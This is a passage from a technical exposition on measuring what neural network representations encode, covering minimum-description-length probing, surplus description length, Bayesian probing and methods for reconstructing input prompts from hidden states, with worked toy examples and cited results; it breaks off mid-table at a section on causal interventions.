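The gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe can show that a property has become harder to read, but only roughly how much harder. It also compares only final scores, so it misses any change in the number of labelled examples a probe needs to reach them. Description length measures both kinds of difficulty on one scale, in bits.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) treat a probe as a way of compressing labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. The total is the probe's cross-entropy summed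 over the examples.

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the description length also includes the bits needed to convey it. Otherwise, Alice could use a large probe that had memorised every label and send the labels in almost no bits. Voita and Titov give two ways to count the bits for the probe.

### The online code

The online code conveys the probe without sending any of its weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure, and on where each block of labels ends: t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
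2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those t₁ examples. They use the same seed and procedure, so they get the same probe.
4. Alice encodes the next block with the probe, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
5. They both train a new probe on all the labels Bob has so far, and repeat until he has the whole dataset.

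The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ|zⱼ)

where pᵢ is the probe after training on the first tᵢ examples, i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The probe that encodes a label has never seen that label, so memorising doesn't help. In practice nobody sends anything. The researcher trains a probe on larger and larger subsets and adds up the losses.

In this invented example, a researcher has 1,024 balanced yes-or-no labels and runs the online code at three checkpoints.

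| Labels sent | Labels used for training | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits | C: bits (1 per label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | none | 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 0.5 | 16 | 1.0 | 32 | 32 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 0.9 | 57.6 | 64 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 0.7 | 89.6 | 128 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 0.1 | 25.6 | 0.3 | 76.8 | 256 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.05 | 25.6 | 0.05 | 25.6 | 512 |
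| Total | | | 144 | | 313.6 | 1,024 |

A and B end with the same loss, so comparing only the last probes would show no difference between them. But B's code is more than twice as long because the probe needs more examples to learn the property from B. If A is the earlier checkpoint, the network has re-encoded the property in a form that is harder to learn. A researcher with only 128 training labels would have seen the loss rise from 0.2 to 0.7 bits and might have suspected erasure.

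Voita and Titov also split the total into a data part and a model part. The data part is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had the final probe. At 0.05 bits per label, that is about 51 bits for both A and B. The model part is the total minus the data part, and it measures how many bits go to learning the code, about 93 for A and 262 for B. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a similar difference for fine-tuned language models, using the final model's loss on new examples. They point out that random labels give a value near zero, because training never makes the model better at predicting new ones. Checkpoint C's model part is zero for the same reason. A low model part can therefore mean that the property is easy to learn or that the probe learned nothing, and the final loss shows which.

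C's 1,024 bits show only that this probe could not use the representation to predict the labels with this much data, which is a much weaker claim than erasure. Suppose C's representation consists of 2,000 independent bits, and the label is 1 when an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If all subsets are equally likely beforehand, 1,024 examples are too few to identify the right one, and for practically every new example, half of the remaining candidates predict 0 and half predict 1. Even an ideal learner would need 1 bit per label. With slightly more than 2,000 examples, it could work out the subset by elimination and predict every later label perfectly. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses parity labels of this kind to show how misleading a small dataset can be.

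### The variational code

The variational code counts the cost of the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on α, a prior probability distribution over the weights. Training then chooses a second distribution, β, to minimise

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σⱼ log₂ p_θ(yⱼ|zⱼ)]

where the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the average cost of the labels under those weights. The first is the cost of the weights themselves. It is low when β is close to the prior, and rises as the probe needs more unusual or more precise weights.

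For example, suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is the same as the prior, encoding the weight takes 0 bits, because the probe doesn't depend on the weight having any particular value. If β has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, encoding the weight takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises this to 5.5 bits. Training makes a weight more precise only if doing so reduces the bits needed to encode the labels by at least as much as it increases the bits needed to encode the weight.

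Voita and Titov used a prior that favours sparse probes, so training also removed units the probe didn't need. This shows how large a probe the property requires. The online code is easier to run because it uses an ordinary probe and training procedure.

### Code length compared with accuracy

Voita and Titov tested both codes on part-of-speech labels and on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label. They probed ELMo with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context. In each cell, the first number is for the part-of-speech labels and the second is for the random labels.

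| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels, but their online code was 75% longer, which means they were harder for the probe to learn. When Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe at this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of them, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten. Pruning also left smaller probes for the real labels, with 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, compared with 137 to 481 for the random labels.

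Layers 1 and 2 differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and which one scored higher depended on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 led 97.48 to 97.31; with another, layer 2 led 97.48 to 97.38. The code lengths of the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds. Two neighbouring checkpoints could easily be this close in accuracy.

Code length also distinguished a trained network from a mostly untrained one. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.6% and the code nearly doubled, from 570 to 1,081 kilobits.

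The two codes mostly agreed, with at least one exception. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code for layer 2 was shorter with the trained network (55 kilobits against 65), while the variational code was slightly shorter with the random one (54.3 against 56.8). Voita and Titov also note that Blier and Ollivier, in earlier work on images, found the variational code much worse at compression than the online code. An increase in the variational code's length between checkpoints is therefore worth checking with the online code.

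### What else changes the code length

Dataset size affects the comparison. After 64 labels, the code length is 48 bits for A and 64 bits for both B and C, so B, where the property is hard to extract, can't yet be distinguished from C, where the probe finds nothing. If the dataset grew to 10,240 labels and the loss stayed at 0.05, the totals for A and B would be about 605 and 774 bits. B's code would then be only 1.3 times as long as A's, instead of 2.2 times, although the difference would still be about 170 bits. Checkpoints therefore need to be compared on the same number of labels, and once both probes have learned the property, the difference in bits is more informative than the ratio.

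The block schedule can completely hide the difference between checkpoints A and B. If the blocks ended at 512 and 1,024 examples, the first would take 512 bits to encode and the second 25.6 at both checkpoints, because they differ only in learning that would take place within the first block. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of their 950,028 training words, or about 950, and each later block roughly doubled the total. The order of the examples also affects the result, especially in small datasets, so the researcher should use the same order at both checkpoints or average over several orders.

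Changing the probe family can change the conclusion entirely. In the toy network that keeps a and b but drops their XOR, logistic regression needs about 1 bit per label however much data it gets, as at checkpoint C. An MLP would need only a few examples of each of the four cases to learn the XOR, and its code would look like the one at checkpoint A. Voita and Titov's ten settings were all MLPs with one or two hidden layers, so the stability they report doesn't extend to a switch between logistic regression and an MLP.

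A larger probe may need more labels to outperform a smaller one. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared two probes that detect false statements from a language model's activations. On Qwen2.5-7B, one used 3,584 weights to read the last token at a single layer, and the other used 100,352 weights to read every token at every layer. The small probe did better with few labels, and the large one first overtook it at about 32,000 labels. The two probes could therefore lead a researcher to different conclusions about the same checkpoint, depending on how many labels she had.

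The prior matters most directly in the variational code. If the activations shrink to a tenth of their size between checkpoints, a weight of 2 ± 0.1 must become 20 ± 1 to produce the same scores. Under the normal prior above, encoding that weight then takes 289 bits instead of 5.5. This is the same problem as with the ridge penalty earlier, and standardising the activations at each checkpoint fixes it.

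Rotation can cause a similar problem with a sparse prior. If a property moves from one coordinate to a mixture of a thousand, a linear probe needs many more nonzero weights to read it, so the variational code may lengthen even though a linear probe can still read the property just as accurately. The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's initial weights, regularisation and learning rate play much the same role because they determine which rules the probe learns quickly.

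### Loss against data

Whitney and colleagues object that accuracy and description length both depend on the size of the dataset as well as on the representation. They plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. An ordinary probe score is one point on this curve, and description length is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. Mutual information depends on the curve's limit with unlimited data and an unrestricted probe. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking can depend on how many examples the researcher uses.

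Their parity example can be recast as two checkpoints. At the first, the representation contains a noisy copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. At the second, it contains 100 random bits, and the label is exactly the parity of an unknown subset of them. With the noisy copy, encoding takes about 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. With the 100 random bits, an ideal learner uses 1 bit for each example that isn't a combination of earlier ones, up to a total of 100 bits, and none after that. The first checkpoint therefore has the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the second does beyond that. A researcher with 150 labels would conclude that the property had become harder to extract, although the second representation carries more information about it.

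Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. With 461 part-of-speech labels, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 and 1,018 for layers 1 and 2. With 474,838 labels, layer 0 had the longest, at 92,403 nats, compared with 52,649 and 65,469 for layers 1 and 2.

They propose fixing a target loss ε in advance and asking what it takes to reach it. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe's expected loss is at most ε. The surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

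SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

where Lᵢ is the expected loss after training on i examples. If more data never makes the probe worse, the sum stops growing once the loss reaches ε, so a larger dataset no longer changes the result. The table applies these measures to the three invented checkpoints, with ε at 0.1 bits.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 144 bits | 313.6 bits | 1,024 bits |
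| Surplus description length | 67.2 bits | 236.8 bits | more than 921 bits |
| Smallest tested training set that reaches ε | 256 | 512 | more than 512 |

The entries for C are only lower bounds. The most useful feature of the method is that when no probe has reached the target, the result is "not enough data" rather than a score that looks comparable to the others. In the ELMo experiment, 461 labels gave only lower bounds for all three layers. The full dataset gave 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, but no probe on layer 0 reached the target.

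However, a lower bound can't show whether the network has lost the property. If the network has erased so much that even an unlimited decoder's loss would exceed ε, no amount of data will be enough. With a finite dataset, this case looks the same as one where the property is still encoded but the probe needs more labels to reach ε. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures depend on the probe and how it learns, and they recommend that researchers agree on a standard probe.

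The simplest response to their criticism when comparing two checkpoints is to compare the whole curves, as suggested earlier for accuracy. The curves for A and B meet once the probe has enough labels, so the property has only become harder to learn.

### A Bayesian account of limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, supply the definition of "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues had left open. They replace the unlimited decoder with an agent that starts from a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule on N labelled examples, and then predicts new labels. Write d_N for those examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

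I_θ(Z→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | Z, d_N)

Each term is a cross-entropy, the first for predictions without the representation and the second for predictions with it. The quantity resembles usable information, except that the decoder is trained on only N examples.

Pimentel and Cotterell choose a prior under which the agent at first ignores the representation, so the Bayesian information is zero when N is zero. Under some technical conditions, as N grows, it approaches the true mutual information if the agent's family of probes includes the true distribution, and the usable information for that family if not. If we treat the invented probes as agents of this kind, checkpoint A provides 0.5 bits after 32 labels and checkpoint B provides none, but both provide 0.95 bits after 512. The two checkpoints may have the same mutual information and still differ in Bayesian information at almost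 every N.

Like usable information, this quantity doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so it can rise from one layer to the next.

Bayesian information can also be negative. Suppose two fair bits are independent, but an agent starts out believing that they match with probability 2/3. Its expected log loss on the first bit is 1 bit before it sees the second and 1.085 bits afterward, because seeing the second bit makes it overconfident. The Bayesian information is therefore −0.085 bits, although the true mutual information is zero. In experiments on parts of speech and grammatical relations, Pimentel and Cotterell found that with very little data, high-dimensional representations such as BERT's made less information available than a simple categorical distribution did. The agents had weak priors and overfitted. A low or negative value at small N is therefore poor evidence about what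 a checkpoint contains.

In the Bayesian account, if the agent updates after every label, the online code's total length is −log₂ of the probability the agent assigned in advance to the whole sequence of labels. For the same probe and prior, the variational code's length is this total plus the divergence between β and the agent's exact posterior (its updated distribution over the weights), so it can't be shorter. When β is restricted to simple distributions, the extra length can be large, and it can change between checkpoints even if the property stays equally hard to extract.

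### Ease of extraction across training runs

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured variational code length throughout the training of BERT models from five random seeds. They used 58 checkpoints per seed, from step 0 to step 2 million, and nine tasks, from parts of speech to question answering. Their linear probes read a learned weighted sum of the layers. They divided each code length by the value for the untrained network, which removes the contribution of the dataset and of information that random weights pass on. The untrained network was a strong baseline, with an average F1 score across classes above 60% on parts of speech.

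Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By around step 10,000, the probe for parts of speech had reached over 90% of its final F1 score, but its code length kept falling. For question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, scores improved little while code length continued to fall. In these runs, the properties became easier to extract even when the scores hardly moved. The researchers found no decline to explain, but anyone tracking only F1 could likewise miss a property becoming harder to extract.

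They also compared the subspaces that the probes read, which are the ones spanned by the probes' weights. For two directions a and b, the cosine of the angle between them is |a·b| divided by the product of their lengths. For larger subspaces, they took an orthonormal basis of each, Q_A and Q_B, and used the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B as the cosines. Between successive checkpoints, the angle was about 45° during the steep rise and between 5° and 20° at the end of training.

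These angles measure how much the encoding has drifted, not how hard the property is to extract. Networks trained from different seeds were more than 80° apart at the same training step, yet their scores differed little. The property can therefore be equally easy to extract from two checkpoints separated by a large angle, so a researcher needs both the angle and the score to tell whether the encoding drifted or the property became harder to extract.

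Wu and Wei give the most detailed evidence on label counts. They scored probes by error, defined as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. Over the Qwen2.5 family, the error of their larger probe roughly followed

E(D) = F + (0.5 − F) · D₀/(D₀ + D)

where D is the number of labels, F is the floor that the error approaches, and D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe has covered half the distance from chance to the floor. D₀ was 8,200 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for the one with 72 billion.

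The formula distinguishes a score that falls because F rises from one that falls because D₀ rises. Suppose F is 0.10 at two checkpoints, but D₀ rises from 240 to 8,200. With 1,000 labels, the error rises from 0.18 to 0.46, which looks as if the property has been almost entirely lost. With a million labels, the error is about 0.10 at both checkpoints. If F had risen instead, the error would still be higher at the second checkpoint with a million labels.

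Wu and Wei trained their smaller probe on checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open language model, with 1,000 labels and with a million, but they did not fit this formula to the checkpoints. The probe had to distinguish true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the military a person had served in. With a million labels, the error on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 at step 10,000 to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training and 0.105 at the end of the second. It was 0.111 in the released base model, a small rise that could have several causes. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.177 at step 15,000 to 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the released model. The error with 1,000 labels also fell during pre-training.

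These results show that the property became more readable for this probe, but they don't show whether the floor fell or the probe learned faster. A million labels may not be enough to reach the floor at an early checkpoint. Wu and Wei didn't compute code lengths, and the area under an error curve isn't a description length because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples.

After fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on example responses, its developers trained it on preferences between responses. After this preference training, the probe needed fewer labels to reach almost the same accuracy. With a million labels, its error changed by at most 0.002, but with 1,000 labels, it fell from 0.16 to 0.14. This is a mild version of the difference between checkpoints B and A. Preference training brought no such improvement in the 32-billion-parameter model.

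## Reconstructing the input from the representation

Reconstruction tests every property of the input at once, whereas probes and code lengths test one at a time and give results that depend on the decoder and the number of labels. If a researcher can rebuild the input exactly from the representation Z, then Z still contains the information about every property Y that the input determines, even if a linear probe can't decode it.

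Partial success also gives a guarantee. Suppose she rebuilds all but a fraction e of the inputs exactly, with e below one half. She can then read a yes-or-no property off her reconstructions with an error rate of at most e, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the remaining uncertainty:

H(Y|Z) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With e at 0.025, this is 0.17 bits, so the representation keeps at least 0.83 bits about a balanced property.

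Failure to rebuild the input proves much less. The search may have been too short, or the decoder undertrained. The representation may have lost some other detail, such as capitalisation, while keeping the property in question.

### SIPIT: recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues, who proved that different prompts almost never share a representation, also built SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the representation. The algorithm uses the fact that in a decoder-only model, the representation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

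Suppose a toy network has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and assigns them the numbers 1, 2 and 4. The representation at the first position is the first token's number. At the second position, it is the second token's number plus 0.3 times the first's. The hidden prompt is "a b", so the researcher sees 1 and then 2.3.

1. She runs each token through the network as the first token. The results are 1, 2 and 4, and only a gives the observed 1.
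2. She keeps a and tries each token in second place. The results are 1.3, 2.3 and 4.3, and only b gives the observed 2.3.

SIPIT tries each vocabulary item at most once per position. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, that is at most about a million trials, compared with around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. It usually needs far fewer because it uses the gradient of the mismatch to choose which token to try next.

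Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, where guessing plausible text would not have helped.

| Method | Tokens recovered | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 28 seconds |
| The same search, trying tokens in random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

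SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral-7B and from Llama-3.1-8B, with both models' weights rounded to 4 bits. It took about 2 minutes per prompt for Mistral and 9 for Llama, and tried around 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

The method needs the network's weights and the representations at all positions of one layer. The toy network shows why a single position is harder. These are the second-position representations of all nine prompts:

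| First token | Then a | Then b | Then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| b | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

All nine numbers differ, so 2.3 alone identifies "a b". But without the first position, she can't work out the first token before trying the second, so she has to search whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

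SIPIT recovers each token from the representation at that token's own position, with the earlier tokens already known. So if a probe at the last position stops predicting the third token, SIPIT's success doesn't show that the last position still carries that token. The theorem implies that it does, and a small variation on the search could check this. A researcher would keep every other token at its true value, try every vocabulary token in third place, and see which ones reproduce the last-position representation. If only the true token does, that representation still distinguishes it from every alternative in this context.

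### Gradient-based inversion

A second search method shows how much the success rate depends on the algorithm. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also worked position by position on GPT-2 Small, using its last-layer representations. For each position, they started with an arbitrary embedding and adjusted it by gradient descent until the network's output came close to the observed representation. They then looked up the nearest real tokens, ran each through the network, and accepted the first that matched. SIPIT instead moves to a real token at every step.

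They varied the number of gradient steps and the number of candidate tokens to check, using ten-token prompts from a web-text collection.

| Gradient steps per token | Candidates checked | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

On one set of 100 prompts, the second setting recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token, the third recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds, and SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds. The other two settings therefore missed prompts because their searches failed. A researcher who had run only the second setting might have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 loses the information in about a quarter of the prompts.

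Most of the failures involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of the 542 wrong tokens at the second setting, 417 began with a space, which marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common words being crowded together in the embedding space, where a tiny error leads to a neighbouring token. Names, technical terms and digits lie further apart and were easier to recover. If training packed some embeddings closer together between two checkpoints, this method's success rate could fall even though every prompt could still be identified from its representation.

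In both searches, the researcher can check the answer without knowing the original text. She runs the recovered prompt through the network and compares the resulting representations with the observed ones. For correct prompts, the total squared error stayed around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token it jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger.

### Learned decoders

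A learned decoder is a second network trained on many pairs of representations and inputs to output the input directly from the representation. It doesn't need the first network's weights, and researchers can train it on representations from a single position.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained decoders with 57 million parameters on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. Given only the last position, the decoder recovered 7.8% of the tokens and no complete text, even after training on 500,000 examples. Given every position, a decoder of nearly the same design recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly. According to the theorem, the last position alone also identifies the text, so the difference comes from how accessible the information is to the decoder.

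Badger's decoders recovered about 5% of 512-token texts from small transformers. Badger also reports results for larger pretrained models and shorter texts. Each decoder received one vector per text, and the table gives the percentage of tokens each decoder recovered correctly.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
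| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| BERT large, mathematical text | 72.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

Text embeddings, the single vectors that search engines use to match queries with documents, gave similar results. When Badger trained his small transformer further for retrieval, decoders recovered 5.3% of the tokens in 512-token texts. Some attacks on text embeddings add a correction loop. Vec2Text, as Słowikowski and Majewski describe it, trains a model to revise its guess repeatedly until the guess's embedding matches the target. The loop restores the check against the network that a one-pass decoder lacks.

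Badger concludes that language models' embeddings contain relatively little information about the input, but the low scores may reflect the limits of his decoders. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that decoders rebuilt images better from an untrained image classifier than from a trained one. The paper suggests that training may discard details irrelevant to classification, and may also encode the relevant ones in a form that is harder to invert. In both studies, reconstruction quality alone can't show whether information was lost or became harder to decode.

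### When a decoder fills in the gaps

A learned decoder can also reconstruct content that the representation doesn't contain, because it learns what inputs usually look like and can fill in what is likely. In the table above, BERT's results on mathematical text are nearly twice as good at most lengths. Badger attributes this to less varied text being easier to recover, but such text is also easier to guess.

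*Do You Remember?* (2026) describes a decoder that rebuilt images of faces from a language model's internal representations. The images seemed to preserve the outline of the face, the position of the neck and the skin tone, but a controlled experiment traced these features to what the decoder had learned about faces in general.

Checking the reconstruction against the representation doesn't always catch such errors. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), a decoder learned to sharpen low-resolution images of handwritten digits from a training set without the digits 1, 3 and 4. Some of its reconstructions of those digits were plainly wrong but consistent with the low-resolution images. When several inputs fit a blurred or noisy representation, a match isn't enough to identify which one produced it.

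The usual control is to give the decoder a representation of a different input. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) did this with a decoder that generates text from image embeddings. The decoder scored 32.92 with the right embedding, 21.13 with a shuffled one and 20.25 with zeros. Another decoder, trained on text alone, scored 21.96. So a decoder could get nearly two-thirds of the top score without any information about the particular image.

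Shuffling measures how well the decoder can do with no information about the input, but not how well it can infer missing information from the rest of the input. Suppose sentences mention blood, grass, coal or snow equally often, each with its usual colour 90% of the time and one of the other three colours otherwise. If the representation has kept the noun but lost the colour word, the decoder can still predict the right colour 90% of the time by choosing the noun's usual one.

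| Test | Colour correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 90% |
| Ordinary sentences with shuffled representations | 25% |
| Sentences with colours assigned at random | 25% |

The last row shows that the representation doesn't contain the colour word, although the gap between the first two rows looks like strong evidence that it does. In sentences such as "the green snow", nothing else predicts the colour, so a decoder can do better than chance only by getting it from the representation.

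A low score on such sentences could also mean that the decoder has learned to output the most likely colour when the representation contains only a weak signal of the actual one. The researcher should therefore retrain the decoder on sentences with random colours before drawing a conclusion. Badger found a related effect in encoder–decoder pairs trained to reproduce ordinary text. Their loss was far higher on uniformly random tokens than on ordinary text, so their good reconstructions had relied on the regularities of language.

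### Finding where reconstruction breaks

The injectivity theorem implies that a method like SIPIT should succeed at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Its success can rule out erasure, but showing what changed between two checkpoints requires comparing how much noise or rounding the method tolerates at each.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between candidate tokens. In the toy network, that gap is 1 at both steps, so SIPIT tolerates errors below 0.5. Recovery from the second position alone tolerates only errors below 0.05, because "a b" at 2.3 and "c a" at 2.2 are just 0.1 apart. If she rounds the representations to whole numbers, SIPIT still finds "a b", but the second position becomes 2, which alone fits three prompts.

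To test a particular property, she can use pairs of inputs that differ only in that property, such as the same sentence with a singular or a plural noun. At each checkpoint, she adds random noise to one of the two representations and tries to tell which input it came from. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the clean representations are a distance D apart, the best possible decoder is right with probability

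Φ(D / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It falls to 75% when σ is about 0.74 × D. If D shrinks from 2 to 0.02 between checkpoints, the breaking point falls from about 1.5 to 0.015. When the activations themselves have changed size, she should express both numbers relative to their typical size.

A lower breaking point suggests that the network now stores the difference at a smaller scale, which could explain why a standard probe misses it. If the breaking point hasn't moved but the linear probe's accuracy has fallen, it is more likely that the network has changed the form in which it stores the difference. The distance D reflects everything that changes with the noun, so she should look for a consistent shift across many pairs.

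The effect of rounding is harder to predict than that of noise, because the bound from von Strauss covers only the worst case. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates lie between 1 and 2, where the 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of 1/128. The bound then guarantees that two representations stay distinct only if they are more than 0.5 apart. A distance of 0.02, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by about 0.0003, or 4% of a step. About 4% of the coordinates, or 164, should then have a rounding boundary between their two values and round differently, so the stored vectors would still differ. If only one coordinate changed by 0.0003, rounding would remove the difference 96% of the time. The researcher therefore has to round the actual activations and compare them. If the stored vectors are identical at the precision in use, the network has erased the difference between those inputs.

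Bell's experiments show two ways to misread this kind of test. When he added equal noise to every coordinate and retrained the all-position decoder on noisy data, exact recovery fell from 94% to 22.6%. That overstates the loss, because the share of correct tokens fell only from 99.8% to 95.3%. Exact recovery requires all 32 tokens to be right, and 0.953³² is about 0.21, so a small error rate per token accounts for nearly the whole drop. Another kind of noise, larger in the coordinates that matter less to the model's predictions, reduced the share of correct tokens to 1.1%. Bell did not run a decoder on shuffled activations, so he can't say whether a decoder could reach 1.1% by guessing.

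The second risk is that the decoder fails while the information is still there. In Mistral-7B, Bell put the noise into 128 chosen directions and tried to identify the prompt among 500 by finding the nearest representation, which worked only 7% of the time. A search that accounted for the shape of the noise gave those directions little weight and worked every time. The point at which decoding fails is therefore a property of the representation only if the decoder makes good use of what is known about the noise.

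### Has the network erased the tokens?

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a steep fall in linear probe accuracy from one layer to the next in a trained model. Although the fall is across layers rather than training checkpoints, it raises the same question of whether information was erased or re-encoded. Exact inversion changes how we might interpret the fall.

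Language models often split a word into pieces that mean little on their own. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht and colleagues used 428,000 tokens of varied text to train linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe predicted the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. The probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens in the prompts. The same pattern appeared at the ends of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia in Llama-2-7b and 91,935 in Llama-3-8b. The researchers propose that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word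 or name, and they call the effect "erasure", usually in quotation marks.

They also used the effect to build a score for finding such units. For a sequence of n tokens, the score averages 2n + 1 changes in the probes' probability for the correct token between layer 1 and layer 9. A drop for a token inside the sequence raises the score, and a drop for a token before the sequence lowers it. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b and about 900 for Llama-3-8b. Multi-token words or named entities made up 44.9% of the Llama-2-7b sequences but only 5% of the Llama-3-8b sequences.

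The highest scores can't come from forgetting alone. Three of the 2n + 1 changes always concern tokens before the sequence, and no change can exceed 1. In a three-token sequence, forgetting inside the sequence can therefore contribute at most 4/7, or 0.57. The three-token sequence "lower case" scored 0.74, so the rest must come from earlier tokens becoming easier to read between the two layers. The same holds for nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences that Feucht and colleagues list for Llama-2-7b on a sample of varied text.

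Strictly speaking, "erasure" is probably the wrong word. SIPIT bears directly on the claim that the last token "forgets" itself, because it identifies each token from the representation at that token's own position. It did so without error in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models in the study. For the preceding tokens, the evidence is the injectivity theorem, which von Strauss extended to every layer. If the theorem applies to these models, the representation at "astern" still determines "ort" and "he".

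The probes could have failed simply because their training data lacked many of the names they were tested on. If the model gives "northeastern" a direction of its own, a linear probe can learn to connect that direction with "ort" only from examples of the word. To rule out an imbalance between names and other text, Feucht and colleagues checked how often the test sequences appeared in the probes' training data. The rates were similar, and the median was zero for both, so for a typical name the probe had no example from which to learn a code specific to that name. This matters much less where the model still stores each token separately, because a probe can then apply what it learned from other words.

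To test this explanation, a researcher could train new probes only on the last tokens of words, with many occurrences of each word. If accuracy recovered, the preceding tokens would still be linearly readable, and the early layers would have changed only how many examples a probe needs. If accuracy didn't recover, the researcher could replace "ort" with other tokens, keep the rest of the text fixed, and check whether the representation at "astern" changes. "Erasure" would be accurate only if the representation stayed the same.

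## Testing whether the network still uses the property

Probes and reconstruction show what a researcher can recover from a representation, but the network may not use any of it. To find out what the output depends on, she needs a causal intervention.

Whether the property is present at a given site is a separate question from whether the output depends on it. A linear probe's score could drop under any of the four combinations of answers.

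| Present at this site? | Output depends on the property? | What a falling linear probe score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network has probably re-encoded the property, and later layers can read the new code |
| Yes | No | The property survives in a form the probe reads less well, and the network does without it |
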